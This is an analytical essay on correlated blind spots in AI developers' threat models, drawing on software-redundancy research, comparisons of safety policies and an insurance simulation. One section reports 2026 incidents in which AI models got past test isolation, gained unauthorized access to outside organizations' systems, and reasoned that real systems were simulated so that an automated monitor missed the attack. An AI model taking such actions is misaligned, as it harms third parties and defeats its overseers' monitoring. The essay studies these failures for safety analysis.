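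Choosing β is largely a matter of judgment. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, has a 37-question checklist that yields values between 1 and 10 percent for sensors. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the standard does not explain the scores. The nuclear industry has run an international project since 1994 to collect data on common-cause failures, but AI developers have nothing similar for threat models.

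The model also assumes that a common cause disables every component, so it can't represent a shared difficulty that leads three out of five developers to miss a pathway. And β gives the size of the common share but not its source. An analyst who looked for shared staff, software and procedures and found none might set β close to zero. An experiment with computer programmers shows why that could be a serious mistake.

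### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority's answer. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its flaps and slats, and Swedish State Railways used another pair for signals around Gothenburg. The expected gain in reliability depended on the assumption that different teams would make unrelated mistakes.

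*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote an antimissile program from the same written requirements. The program had to examine simulated radar points, work out which of 15 conditions they met, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult any book but could not discuss the project with one another.

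To qualify, each program had to pass a different set of 200 randomly generated test cases, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a 28th program, which had already run on several million cases in an earlier study.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was wrong less than 1 percent of the time. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment and its successors, gives 127 as the number of cases on which two or more programs should have failed together by chance, given their individual failure rates. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such cases, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. At least three programs failed together on 704 of those cases, and eight failed together on two.

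Training at the same university doesn't explain the shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every one of them appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer remembered only one of these cases. One of the most experienced programmers, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shared several faults with others. The students also gave similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been the most trouble.

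*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment partly to ambiguities in the requirements. Knight and Leveson rejected that explanation. They said an earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities, and that the mistakes they describe came from gaps in the programmers' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis. If they are right, their experiment measured what happens when people work separately from a sound common document. A common threat model that omits a pathway is more like a document that contains an error, and all 27 programmers could have made the same mistake by following such a document faithfully.

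### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped propose N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said its student programmers had worked casually on a small problem and 200 test cases were too few. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They cited their own study of six programs, in which they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance.

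In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA researchers had not reported any test of independence. Counting identical faults does not test independence, because different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The programs by Knight and Leveson's students also failed less often than the UCLA programs with published failure rates, although the test cases were not strictly comparable. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, collected the same type of data from 20 programs and reached the same conclusion as they did.

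Knight and Leveson have a much stronger argument than their critics on the narrow question of independence. The critics may still be right that a more disciplined process would produce fewer coincident failures, but they offered no controlled comparison.

The UCLA teams had worked from a 64-page specification that prescribed algorithms and required the programs to compare intermediate results. In the reply, Knight and Leveson argued that this made the designs "for all practical purposes, identical", so it was no surprise that checking the programs against one another revealed few identical faults. An overseer who compared five threat models that all followed one detailed template would have the same problem, because the five would agree with one another whether or not the template was right.

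Knight and Leveson's own data show that redundancy can help, and they never claimed it was useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were, on average, about ten times as reliable as single programs. Results varied widely, however, and some groups of three did considerably worse than some individual programs.

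The result also holds for programs that AI writes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors in place of students. According to Shape of Code, the agents produced 23 programs in each of three programming languages. Chance alone would have produced about 6 coincident failures among the Pascal programs, 57 among the Python programs and 6 among the Rust programs, but the researchers observed 426, 424 and 424. The similar totals suggest that mostly the same inputs caused the failures in every language, though the totals alone can't confirm it. When developers ask several companies' AI models to brainstorm harm pathways, the models may likewise leave out the same ones.

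### Why independent teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically how teams that never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Of all the programmers who might take on a job, some fraction θ(x) would write programs that fail on a given input x. This fraction measures how difficult the input is.

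Now pick two programmers at random and keep them apart. On any particular input, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often both fail in general, average this over all the inputs that the programs will meet. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two programs' average failure rates, which would be the chance that both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. So if some inputs are harder than others, as is nearly always true in practice, programs from two separate teams fail together more often than they would if they failed independently.

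Eckhardt and Lee give an example with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another, and the two conditions are equally common. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, and if the coins were independent, both would land tails 25 percent of the time. In fact, both land tails 26 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26). Neither coin affects the other, but if one lands tails, the second condition probably holds, which makes tails more likely for the other coin too. In the same way, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes other programs more likely to fail on it.

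The excess depends on how much difficulty varies, not on its average, so it affects good programmers too. Eckhardt and Lee invented a plausible-looking distribution in which an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would reduce the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. With their distribution, the vote reduced it by a factor of about 100. Getting below one failure in a billion took 17 programs, instead of the five needed if failures were independent.

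They also found that adding programs can make a majority vote worse. If most programmers get a particular input wrong, a larger group of programs is more likely to vote for the wrong answer.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard with method A may be easy with method B, so each method gets its own measure of difficulty. For one program from each method:

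P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance takes the place of the variance, and it can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming this for a real project. But using different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. If two methods are equally reliable and their difficulty varies equally across inputs, a mixed pair does better than a matched pair, unless each input is equally hard for both methods, in which case the pairs do equally well. When several teams must share a few methods, Littlewood and Miller found that spreading the methods as evenly as possible is best, other things being equal. With five teams and three methods, two teams should use A, two B and one C, rather than three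 using A. This result applies to systems that work as long as any one program is right. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for majority votes among three programs.

### Five developers

The same reasoning applies to threat models if we treat an input as a harm pathway, a program as one developer's threat model, and a failure as a miss. The numbers that follow are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose there are 1,000 real pathways, of which 900 are ordinary and 100 are hard. Each of five developers misses an ordinary pathway with probability 0.1 and a hard one with probability 0.9. In the hospital example, entry by deceptive email might be ordinary and entry through a software supplier might be hard. The developers don't copy one another, and for any particular pathway one developer's miss has no effect on the others. Then:

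- each developer misses 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of pathways
- all five miss 0.9 × 0.1⁵ + 0.1 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9 percent
- if misses were fully independent, all five would miss 0.18⁵ ≈ 0.02 percent

Each developer misses 180 pathways, and all five miss the same 59. If their misses were fully independent, there would probably be no pathway that all five miss. The 59 shared misses are about 300 times what independence predicts, and nearly all of them are hard pathways. No developer copied another, so separate work does not guarantee diversity. If one developer has missed a pathway, the chance that a second has missed it too is 50 percent, compared with 18 percent under independence.

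The beta-factor model would describe these developers only roughly. Any two of them both miss 9 percent of pathways. If an analyst chose β to match that figure, the model would predict that all five miss about 8 percent. That is too high because the model doesn't allow for a difficulty that causes only some developers to miss a pathway.

The developers could organize their work in several ways:

| Arrangement | Each developer misses | All five miss |
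|---|---|---|
| Work separately and share nothing | 18% | 5.9% |
| All adopt one analysis of average quality | 18% | 18% |
| Work separately, then pool the lists | 5.9% | 5.9% |

If all five companies adopt a single analysis of average quality, each gets a list as good as the one it would have written itself, so none has reason to notice a loss. But the number of pathways that no company examines rises from 59 to 180. If they work separately and then pool their lists, each company misses only 59.

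The companies end up with identical threat models whether they adopt one list or pool five. An outsider who saw only the final documents could not tell which they had done, but the adopted list omits three times as many pathways as the pooled one. The pooled list omits fewer because five searches took place before the companies settled on it.

### Sharing before or after the work

Suppose that one developer circulates its list, the other four read it before they start, and reading it makes them search half as effectively. Each of the four then has a 0.45 probability, instead of 0.9, of finding an ordinary pathway that the list omits, and a 0.05 probability, instead of 0.1, of finding a hard one. The combined list misses 8.2 percent of pathways. That is much better than the 18 percent missed if the four adopted the first list unchanged, but worse than the 5.9 percent missed if all five finished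 their lists before sharing them.

Sharing the list first might instead produce the best list of all, if the four used the time they saved on ordinary pathways to work on hard ones. Isolation also has drawbacks. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against separately written programs for its 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, whose conversations were an important defense against errors in the requirements.

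How much the common list misses also depends on the rule for including a pathway. The 5.9 percent figure assumes that the list includes every real pathway that at least one developer found. If the companies keep only pathways that at least three of the five found, the list misses 10.7 percent, because three developers almost never find the same hard pathway. Adding developers would barely help under this majority rule, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee identified. Most developers miss the hard pathways, so most members of a larger group would miss them too. If one finder is enough, a pool of 20 developers would miss only 1.2 percent. An industry body that lists only the pathways its members agree on would lose much of the benefit of having several members.

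A list of every pathway developers suggest will include some that could never work, and someone has to remove them. Reviewers need a way to recognize unusual but real pathways that doesn't rely on counting how many companies thought of them.

### Different methods

Developers could also reduce their shared misses by using different methods. Suppose three of them use method A, which begins with what attackers want, and two use method B, which begins with what the AI system can do. Each method makes 100 of the 1,000 pathways hard, but no pathway is hard under both. Each developer still misses 18 percent of pathways, but only 0.08 percent are missed by all five. If half of each method's hard pathways are also hard under the other method, all five miss 3.0 percent, about half the original 5.9 percent. Nearly all of those are pathways that are hard under both methods.

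An unusual method can be worth using for a second opinion on a threat model, even if it is much less reliable. A second team just like the developer's own would miss half of the pathways that the first team missed. A team whose misses were unrelated to the first team's would be more useful as long as it missed fewer than half of all pathways. For example, if the first team and a similar second team each missed 18 percent of pathways, their combined list would miss 9 percent. Replacing the second team with one that had unrelated misses would reduce that to 7.2 percent, even if the new team missed 40 percent of pathways on its own.

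If the unusual team missed 60 percent of all pathways, however, the combined list would miss 10.8 percent, and the developer would do better to hire another team like its own. Littlewood and colleagues point out that pairing the best method with a very different but inferior one can do worse than using the best method twice, and that two inferior methods can do better than the best method used twice if they are different enough. To know which case applies, a developer would need detailed figures on what each method misses, which rarely exist even for software.

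### When the common analysis is better than average

The comparison so far assumes that the common analysis is no better than one developer's own. Supporters of common threat models could fairly object that a joint team would have more experts and time. How good the common analysis would have to be depends on what developers would do without it.

If a joint team misses more than 18 percent of pathways, developers would do better on their own. If it misses between 5.9 and 18 percent, each developer gets a better list than it would have written alone, but the industry as a whole misses more pathways. For example, if the team misses 2 percent of ordinary pathways and 60 percent of hard ones, the number each developer misses out of 1,000 falls from 180 to 78, while the number that nobody examines rises from 59 to 78. That may be a good trade, depending on how much protection society gets when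 only one of the five developers guards against a pathway.

If the common analysis misses fewer than 5.9 percent of pathways, it beats separate work in both respects and also beats pooling. To do this, the joint team would have to find more than 41 percent of the hard pathways, even if it found every ordinary one, while a single developer finds 10 percent of the hard ones.

A joint team drawn from all five companies would do exactly as well as the pooled list if every member noticed what they would have noticed alone and told the others. It would do better if one member's idea prompted another's, and worse if members settled early on a few familiar scenarios and stopped looking. We can't tell from the calculation which of these is more likely, but it is a reason to ask members to write down their own lists before they meet.

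### What the illustration assumes

The results depend heavily on how likely a developer is to miss a hard pathway. The next table varies only that likelihood and treats ordinary pathways as before.

| Chance that a developer misses a hard pathway | Each developer misses | Pooled list misses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 18% | 5.9% |
| 99% | 18.9% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 19% | 10% |

Pooling is most useful for pathways that developers can find, but only with difficulty. If no developer can conceive of a pathway, five separate searches will miss it just as one would. To find it, the companies would need people with different knowledge.

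Several other assumptions favor separate work or pooling. Real developers don't work in isolation, and anything they share, such as advisers or published research, would raise their joint misses above 5.9 percent. The calculation also assumes that each company reads, understands and acts on the pooled list. A company might not want to tell competitors about a weakness it found, and a detailed description of a new attack could be dangerous.

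The example also counts all pathways equally. Missing the hard pathways together may do little damage if they tend to be unusual ones that attackers would also struggle to find, but it could do a great deal if attackers look for what developers have overlooked.

The hardest assumption to check is the number of pathways that everyone misses. Knight and Leveson could count shared failures because they had a 28th program to supply the right answers, but threat modelers have no reference set of correct answers. Even with one, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

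Developers might try to estimate what they have missed from how much their lists overlap. Biologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. In the illustration, two developers each find 820 pathways, and 730 appear on both lists. If their misses were independent, the total number of pathways would be about 820 × 820 ÷ 730 = 921. The two lists together contain 910, so the developers would conclude that both had missed only about 11, when the true number is 90. The hard pathways rarely appear on either list, so they hardly affect the overlap, and the developers would take their agreement as a sign that they had found nearly everything.

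## How alike AI developers' threat models already are

Unlike the five developers in the illustration, who shared nothing until they had finished, real developers read one another's policies, hire the same testers and are subject to some of the same laws. Even without a binding common model, most of them list the same few domains of harm. They agree much less about attackers, baselines and how much risk is acceptable.

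### Domains of harm

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025 and lists the threat models each one covers. Sorted by domain, the lists give these counts:

| Domain of harm | All 12 policies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 11 | 4 |
| Cyberattacks | 11 | 4 |
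| Automated AI research | 6 | 3 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication | 4 | 1 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 | 1 |
| Discrimination | 2 | 0 |

The count for cyberattacks includes Cohere because its policy covers malware. Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" category includes AI research, so it counts under AI research, not loss of control.

Biological weapons and cyberattacks, the top two rows, are such obvious dangers that the companies might all have listed them independently, so those rows aren't evidence of copying. The lower rows are more informative. Google DeepMind's list contained every domain on the other three companies' lists, plus two that none of them had, misalignment and manipulation. Pooling the four lists would therefore have added nothing to Google DeepMind's and three domains to Meta's. In the illustration, most developers similarly missed the same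 hard pathways. However, a company may leave out a domain because it thinks the danger less urgent. OpenAI had already considered persuasion, which it tracked in its first framework and dropped in April 2025.

None of the twelve companies is Chinese, but the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which develops the Intern models, wrote a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory tested models for seven dangers. Six match the six threat models that METR found in the companies' policies: biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication, persuasion and deception. The seventh is collusion between AI systems. The match is probably this close partly because the laboratory and the companies read some of the same work.

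Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed their documents since METR's comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Misalignment was not on METR's list for Anthropic. Cyberattacks were on the list but now have no threshold, although Anthropic still tests its models' hacking abilities.

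OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets risk tiers for the European code's four "specified systemic risks", including harmful manipulation and loss of control. In its May 2026 announcement, OpenAI says this framework explains how its practices align with legal requirements, while the older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its own approach. Anthropic similarly uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. The two companies therefore look more alike in the documents they write for regulators than in their voluntary policies.

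This matters most for harmful manipulation. In December 2025, Google DeepMind was the only one of the four companies with a threshold for it. OpenAI now has tiers for it in the regulatory document. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it, but Anthropic signed the European code and so must assess manipulation anyway. Meta did not sign the code, and the policy that METR examined has no category for manipulation.

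### Attackers and baselines

The policies of Anthropic, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all consider two biological weapons scenarios. In one, people with limited training make a known weapon, and in the other, experts make a new one. Meta and Microsoft also consider experts who make known weapons. None of the five has a threshold for a novice who makes a new weapon, though OpenAI's threshold for a system that can carry out the whole process without human intervention comes close. The omission may be harmless, because a model that could help a novice make a new weapon would presumably have crossed one of the other thresholds already. But because all five policies share the omission, comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

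Zhang's survey found that the companies describe these attackers in very different levels of detail. They also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's excludes generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which seems to mean compared with everything else now available.

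Suppose an attacker succeeds 2 percent of the time with the tools of 2021, 5 percent with the best models of 2023, 12 percent with the best competing model today, and 15 percent with a developer's new model. The new model adds 13, 10 or 3 percentage points, depending on which of the first three is the baseline. The companies could agree on the attacker, the task and the measurements and still disagree about whether the help is "significant".

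### Common origins and common testers

The policies share an origin. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to publish one. Many of the companies that followed had promised to write one at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and they had little reason to start from scratch when they could draw on a competitor's published policy.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A threat omitted from an early policy could therefore also be missing from the official list that the law sets for companies. The law can also add threats, as it did with manipulation, which few companies covered before the European code required signatories to assess it.

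METR also works as an outside evaluator. According to its website, it has piloted risk assessments with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. This makes METR a coupling factor, in the engineers' terms from the last section. If its staff had never thought of a pathway, that pathway might be missing from several companies' threat models, from METR's reviews and from its advice to the regulator.

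But outside evaluators also find things that a company's own staff have missed. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A shared evaluator probably reduces each company's omissions but makes the remaining ones more alike across companies. The number of pathways that everyone misses could go up or down depending on which effect is larger, and there is no data on that.

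Not every company uses the same evaluators for every model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests many new models before release, but in September 2026 the *Financial Times* revealed that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

Developers also use the same written tests. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published results on a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio and on questions from LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks. The results appeared in the system cards, or reports on new models, for OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Shared tests make the scores easier to compare, but if the questions are a poor guide to laboratory skill, both companies will be wrong in the same direction. This may be happening, since models from mid-2025 did well on written biology tests, yet the laboratory trial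 of novices found no clear benefit from using them.

### Risk measured against competitors

If a developer measures only the risk its model adds to that of models already on the market, its estimate depends on its competitors' estimates. Suppose no release may raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 5 percentage points over what is already available. Without AI, the chance is 2 percent. Company A releases a model that raises it to 6 percent, then B's model raises it to 10 and C's to 14. Each company has followed the rule by adding only 4 points, but together they have added 12. The Frontier Model Forum warns about this "risk creep".

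The method also passes errors from one company to the next. Suppose A's model really raises the chance to only 3 percent, not the 6 percent A published. B relies on the published figure and concludes that its own model adds 4 points, when it actually adds 7 and breaks the rule. A's overly cautious estimate has made B's too optimistic. If B had measured from the original 2 percent, A's mistake would not have affected B's estimate.

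Companies still have reasons to consider their competitors. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of others from more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. GovAI, commenting on Anthropic's change, considers honesty about such constraints better than commitments a company won't keep.

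These clauses make the companies' decisions less independent, even though they don't prevent any company from seeing a pathway. If one company overlooks a danger and releases a model, its competitors may treat the release as a reason to relax their own precautions, even if their analysts had noticed the danger.

### Language models as analysts

AI developers now use language models to check their own safety work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. If analysts at several companies ask similar models to suggest harm pathways or criticize a draft, the models may all leave out the same things.

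Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On the questions from one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

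Part of that 60 percent must come from the questions, since some wrong answers would tempt anyone. The figure shows that different models' errors are far from independent, but it doesn't show that models are more alike than human experts are.

Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that allows for accuracy. Two very good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

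similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that are each right on 90 percent of four-option questions would agree on about 81.3 percent of them if their errors were independent. If they actually agree on 90 percent, their similarity is (0.9 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it, which is a concern for a company that asks one model to review another's draft.

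Listing harm pathways is more like an open-ended writing task than a multiple-choice test. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai, Li and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. The 2026 experiment with coding agents, described in the last section, found the same lack of independence in programs. Nobody seems to have run such a study on threat models, but it would be surprising if they were an exception.

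Analysts can get some independence from a model by controlling what it reads. In the most serious incident described below, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing in its reasoning that they were simulated. When Anthropic tested one type of automated monitor on the record of this incident, the monitor accepted that reasoning and missed the attack. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to recognize a real system. Because they were the same model, their better judgment came from not having read the first copy's conclusions. A company that wants a second opinion from a model should probably withhold its own draft at first.

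### A test case from 2026

Several times in 2026, developers and testers reported that AI models under evaluation had reached real systems outside the test. Anthropic described four such incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems while trying to complete the exercises. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes models that got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised some of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also went beyond the intended scope in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. AISI had deliberately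 turned on internet access, as it normally did at the time.

More reports came in the autumn. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites and submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says their impact was minimal.

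In this harm pathway, a developer gives a task to a model that can reach outside systems, and the model does damage there by pursuing the task recklessly, with no attacker involved. The incidents are an example of a blind spot if the companies' earlier threat models left this pathway out. If those threat models included it, the companies knew about the danger and guarded against it poorly.

The published threat models mostly left out the possibility that a model would break into an unrelated company on its own. In METR's comparison, neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's covered misalignment or loss of control, and their cyber thresholds were mainly about people who misuse a model. Anthropic (2025) had published a pilot report on harmful autonomous actions, but limited it to actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its July 2026 policy has much the same limit. It addresses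 sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely, such as a model tampering with the training of its successors, so a break-in at an unrelated company would not usually qualify.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes somewhat closer. It requires safeguards during development, not just at release, for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold. It also names autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards as research subjects, but sets no thresholds for them. However, OpenAI did not place any model at the Critical level until September 1, 2026, when it published *Path to Astra*. About two weeks earlier, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing.

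The behavior was not a surprise, since OpenAI's system card for its o1 models had described a small-scale version in 2024. During a cybersecurity exercise, the target failed to start, and the model used a misconfiguration to reach the system running the test and get the answer there. OpenAI called this benign but noted that the model had gathered extra resources when its goal proved impossible. Anthropic attributes its incidents to recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and it likewise says its earlier system cards had described milder forms of both. It concludes that the incidents were more severe than anything it had reported before, but not a new kind of failure.

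The companies had also meant to isolate the tests from the internet, which would have been a barrier against this pathway. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the isolation had worked. Developers may isolate a test partly to keep the results clean, so the barrier alone doesn't prove that anyone was thinking about harm to outsiders. When Anthropic checked other recent evaluations, it found that models had made use of more misconfigurations, but without compromising outside systems, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic had also already considered the risk that models tamper with an organization's systems. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

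On balance, this looks more like a known pathway with a weak barrier than a pathway the threat models missed, though a more specific scenario was missing. Anthropic says its pre-release tests did not anticipate the incidents because it had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within its scope. AISI had no barrier because its staff had chosen to allow internet access. Their mistake was to underestimate what a model would do with it.

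The companies responded to the misconfigured connection by removing it. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, and Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports a similar step at OpenAI. AISI also no longer allows internet access as standard. All three were able to do this within a few months, which suggests they had understood the pathway well enough but given it too little weight, rather than failed to imagine it.

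Anthropic has also built tests that recreate parts of its own and other companies' incidents, without any agreement on a common threat model. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models.

Two companies and a government institute, AISI, had the same weakness at about the same time, which is consistent with a correlated failure. They shared at least one practice, running cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. But three organizations are a small sample, and developers that have reported no incidents may have had none or may not have searched as thoroughly. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of test runs. It discovered that this search had missed some records, and then found a fourth incident, only while collecting material for METR. It later scanned about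 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

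## When shared errors do more damage than separate ones

Whether three organizations with the same weakness are more dangerous than three with different ones depends on how the damage grows as more developers miss the same pathway.

In the illustration, each of the five developers misses 18 percent of pathways, whether they all work separately or all adopt one analysis of average quality. In both cases, an average of 0.9 developers are unprepared for each pathway. With the common analysis, all five miss the same 18 percent of pathways. This bunching has no effect on the average total damage if every unprepared developer adds the same amount, but it matters when the damage each one adds depends on how many others are unprepared.

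### Three structures of harm

Some harms need only one unprepared developer. A terrorist who wants help making a pathogen needs a single model that will give it, and a second one adds little. For a weakest-link harm like this, what counts is the chance that at least one developer has missed the pathway. With 90 percent ordinary pathways and 10 percent hard ones, the chance under separate work is:

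0.9 × (1 − 0.9⁵) + 0.1 × (1 − 0.1⁵) ≈ 0.47

With the common analysis, the terrorist's chance of finding a gap is only 18 percent. Shared errors are better than separate ones here because five separate analyses give the terrorist five chances to succeed. If the separate analyses' misses were fully independent, the chance would be even higher, at 63 percent. Even a common analysis that missed 40 percent of pathways, more than twice as many as a typical developer's own analysis, would leave fewer openings than separate work.

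Other harms can be prevented if any developer notices the danger in time. Suppose one developer realizes that its model could help criminals break into hospital computer systems through a software supplier. It warns the other developers, and they all add safeguards. With a shared-warning harm like this, damage occurs only if all five developers miss the pathway.

Finally, simultaneous failures can make each other worse. When one hospital group loses its records, ambulances take its patients to neighboring hospitals, but if those have lost their records too, the patients may have nowhere to go. If damage grew with the square of the number of unprepared developers, for example, two would do four times as much damage as one, and five would do 25 times as much.

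| Arrangement | Weakest link: at least one misses | Shared warning: all five miss | Compounding: average damage (one unprepared developer = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work separately | 47% | 5.9% | 2.7 |
| All adopt one analysis of average quality | 18% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Work separately, then pool the lists | 5.9% | 5.9% | 1.5 |

A common analysis of average quality therefore helps with weakest-link harms but makes the other two worse. The square is arbitrary, but the common analysis does worse than separate work whenever each additional failure does more damage than the last. Pooling is never worse than separate work for these harms.

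Whether a harm is weakest-link or shared-warning can depend on how developers behave. Suppose one unprepared developer is enough for harm, each developer that spots a pathway has the same chance of warning the others, and everyone acts on a warning. If developers work separately and never warn each other, at least one is unprepared for 47 percent of pathways. If each warns the others half the time, that falls to 11 percent. Separate work does better than the common analysis once the chance of a warning exceeds about 30 percent per developer.

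### A simulated insurance industry

Insurers use computer models to estimate losses from hurricanes, earthquakes and other catastrophes, and many buy these models from the same few vendors. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) studies what happens when many insurers rely on the same flawed model.

The simulated world has 20,000 properties divided among four regions. Each region has a catastrophe about once every 33 years on average, which affects every property there. Insurers sell policies, pay claims and dividends, and buy cover from reinsurers, which insure insurers. Before selling a policy, an insurer checks that it has enough capital. In the standard version, it needs twice the loss that its risk model predicts for a one-in-200 catastrophe.

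By design, each risk model underestimates the danger in one region and overestimates it in the other three. The regions are alike, so the models are equally accurate, but they err in different places. In one setting every firm uses the same model, and in the others the firms divide evenly among two, three or four models. Heinrich and colleagues ran each setting 400 times, for 4,000 simulated months per run. They used the same catastrophes on the same dates in all four settings, so differences in the weather could not explain the results.

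If an insurer's model underestimates the danger in a region, the insurer sells too many policies there, and a large catastrophe can bankrupt it. If every firm uses that model, they are all overexposed in the same region, whereas only about a quarter are if the firms are divided among four models.

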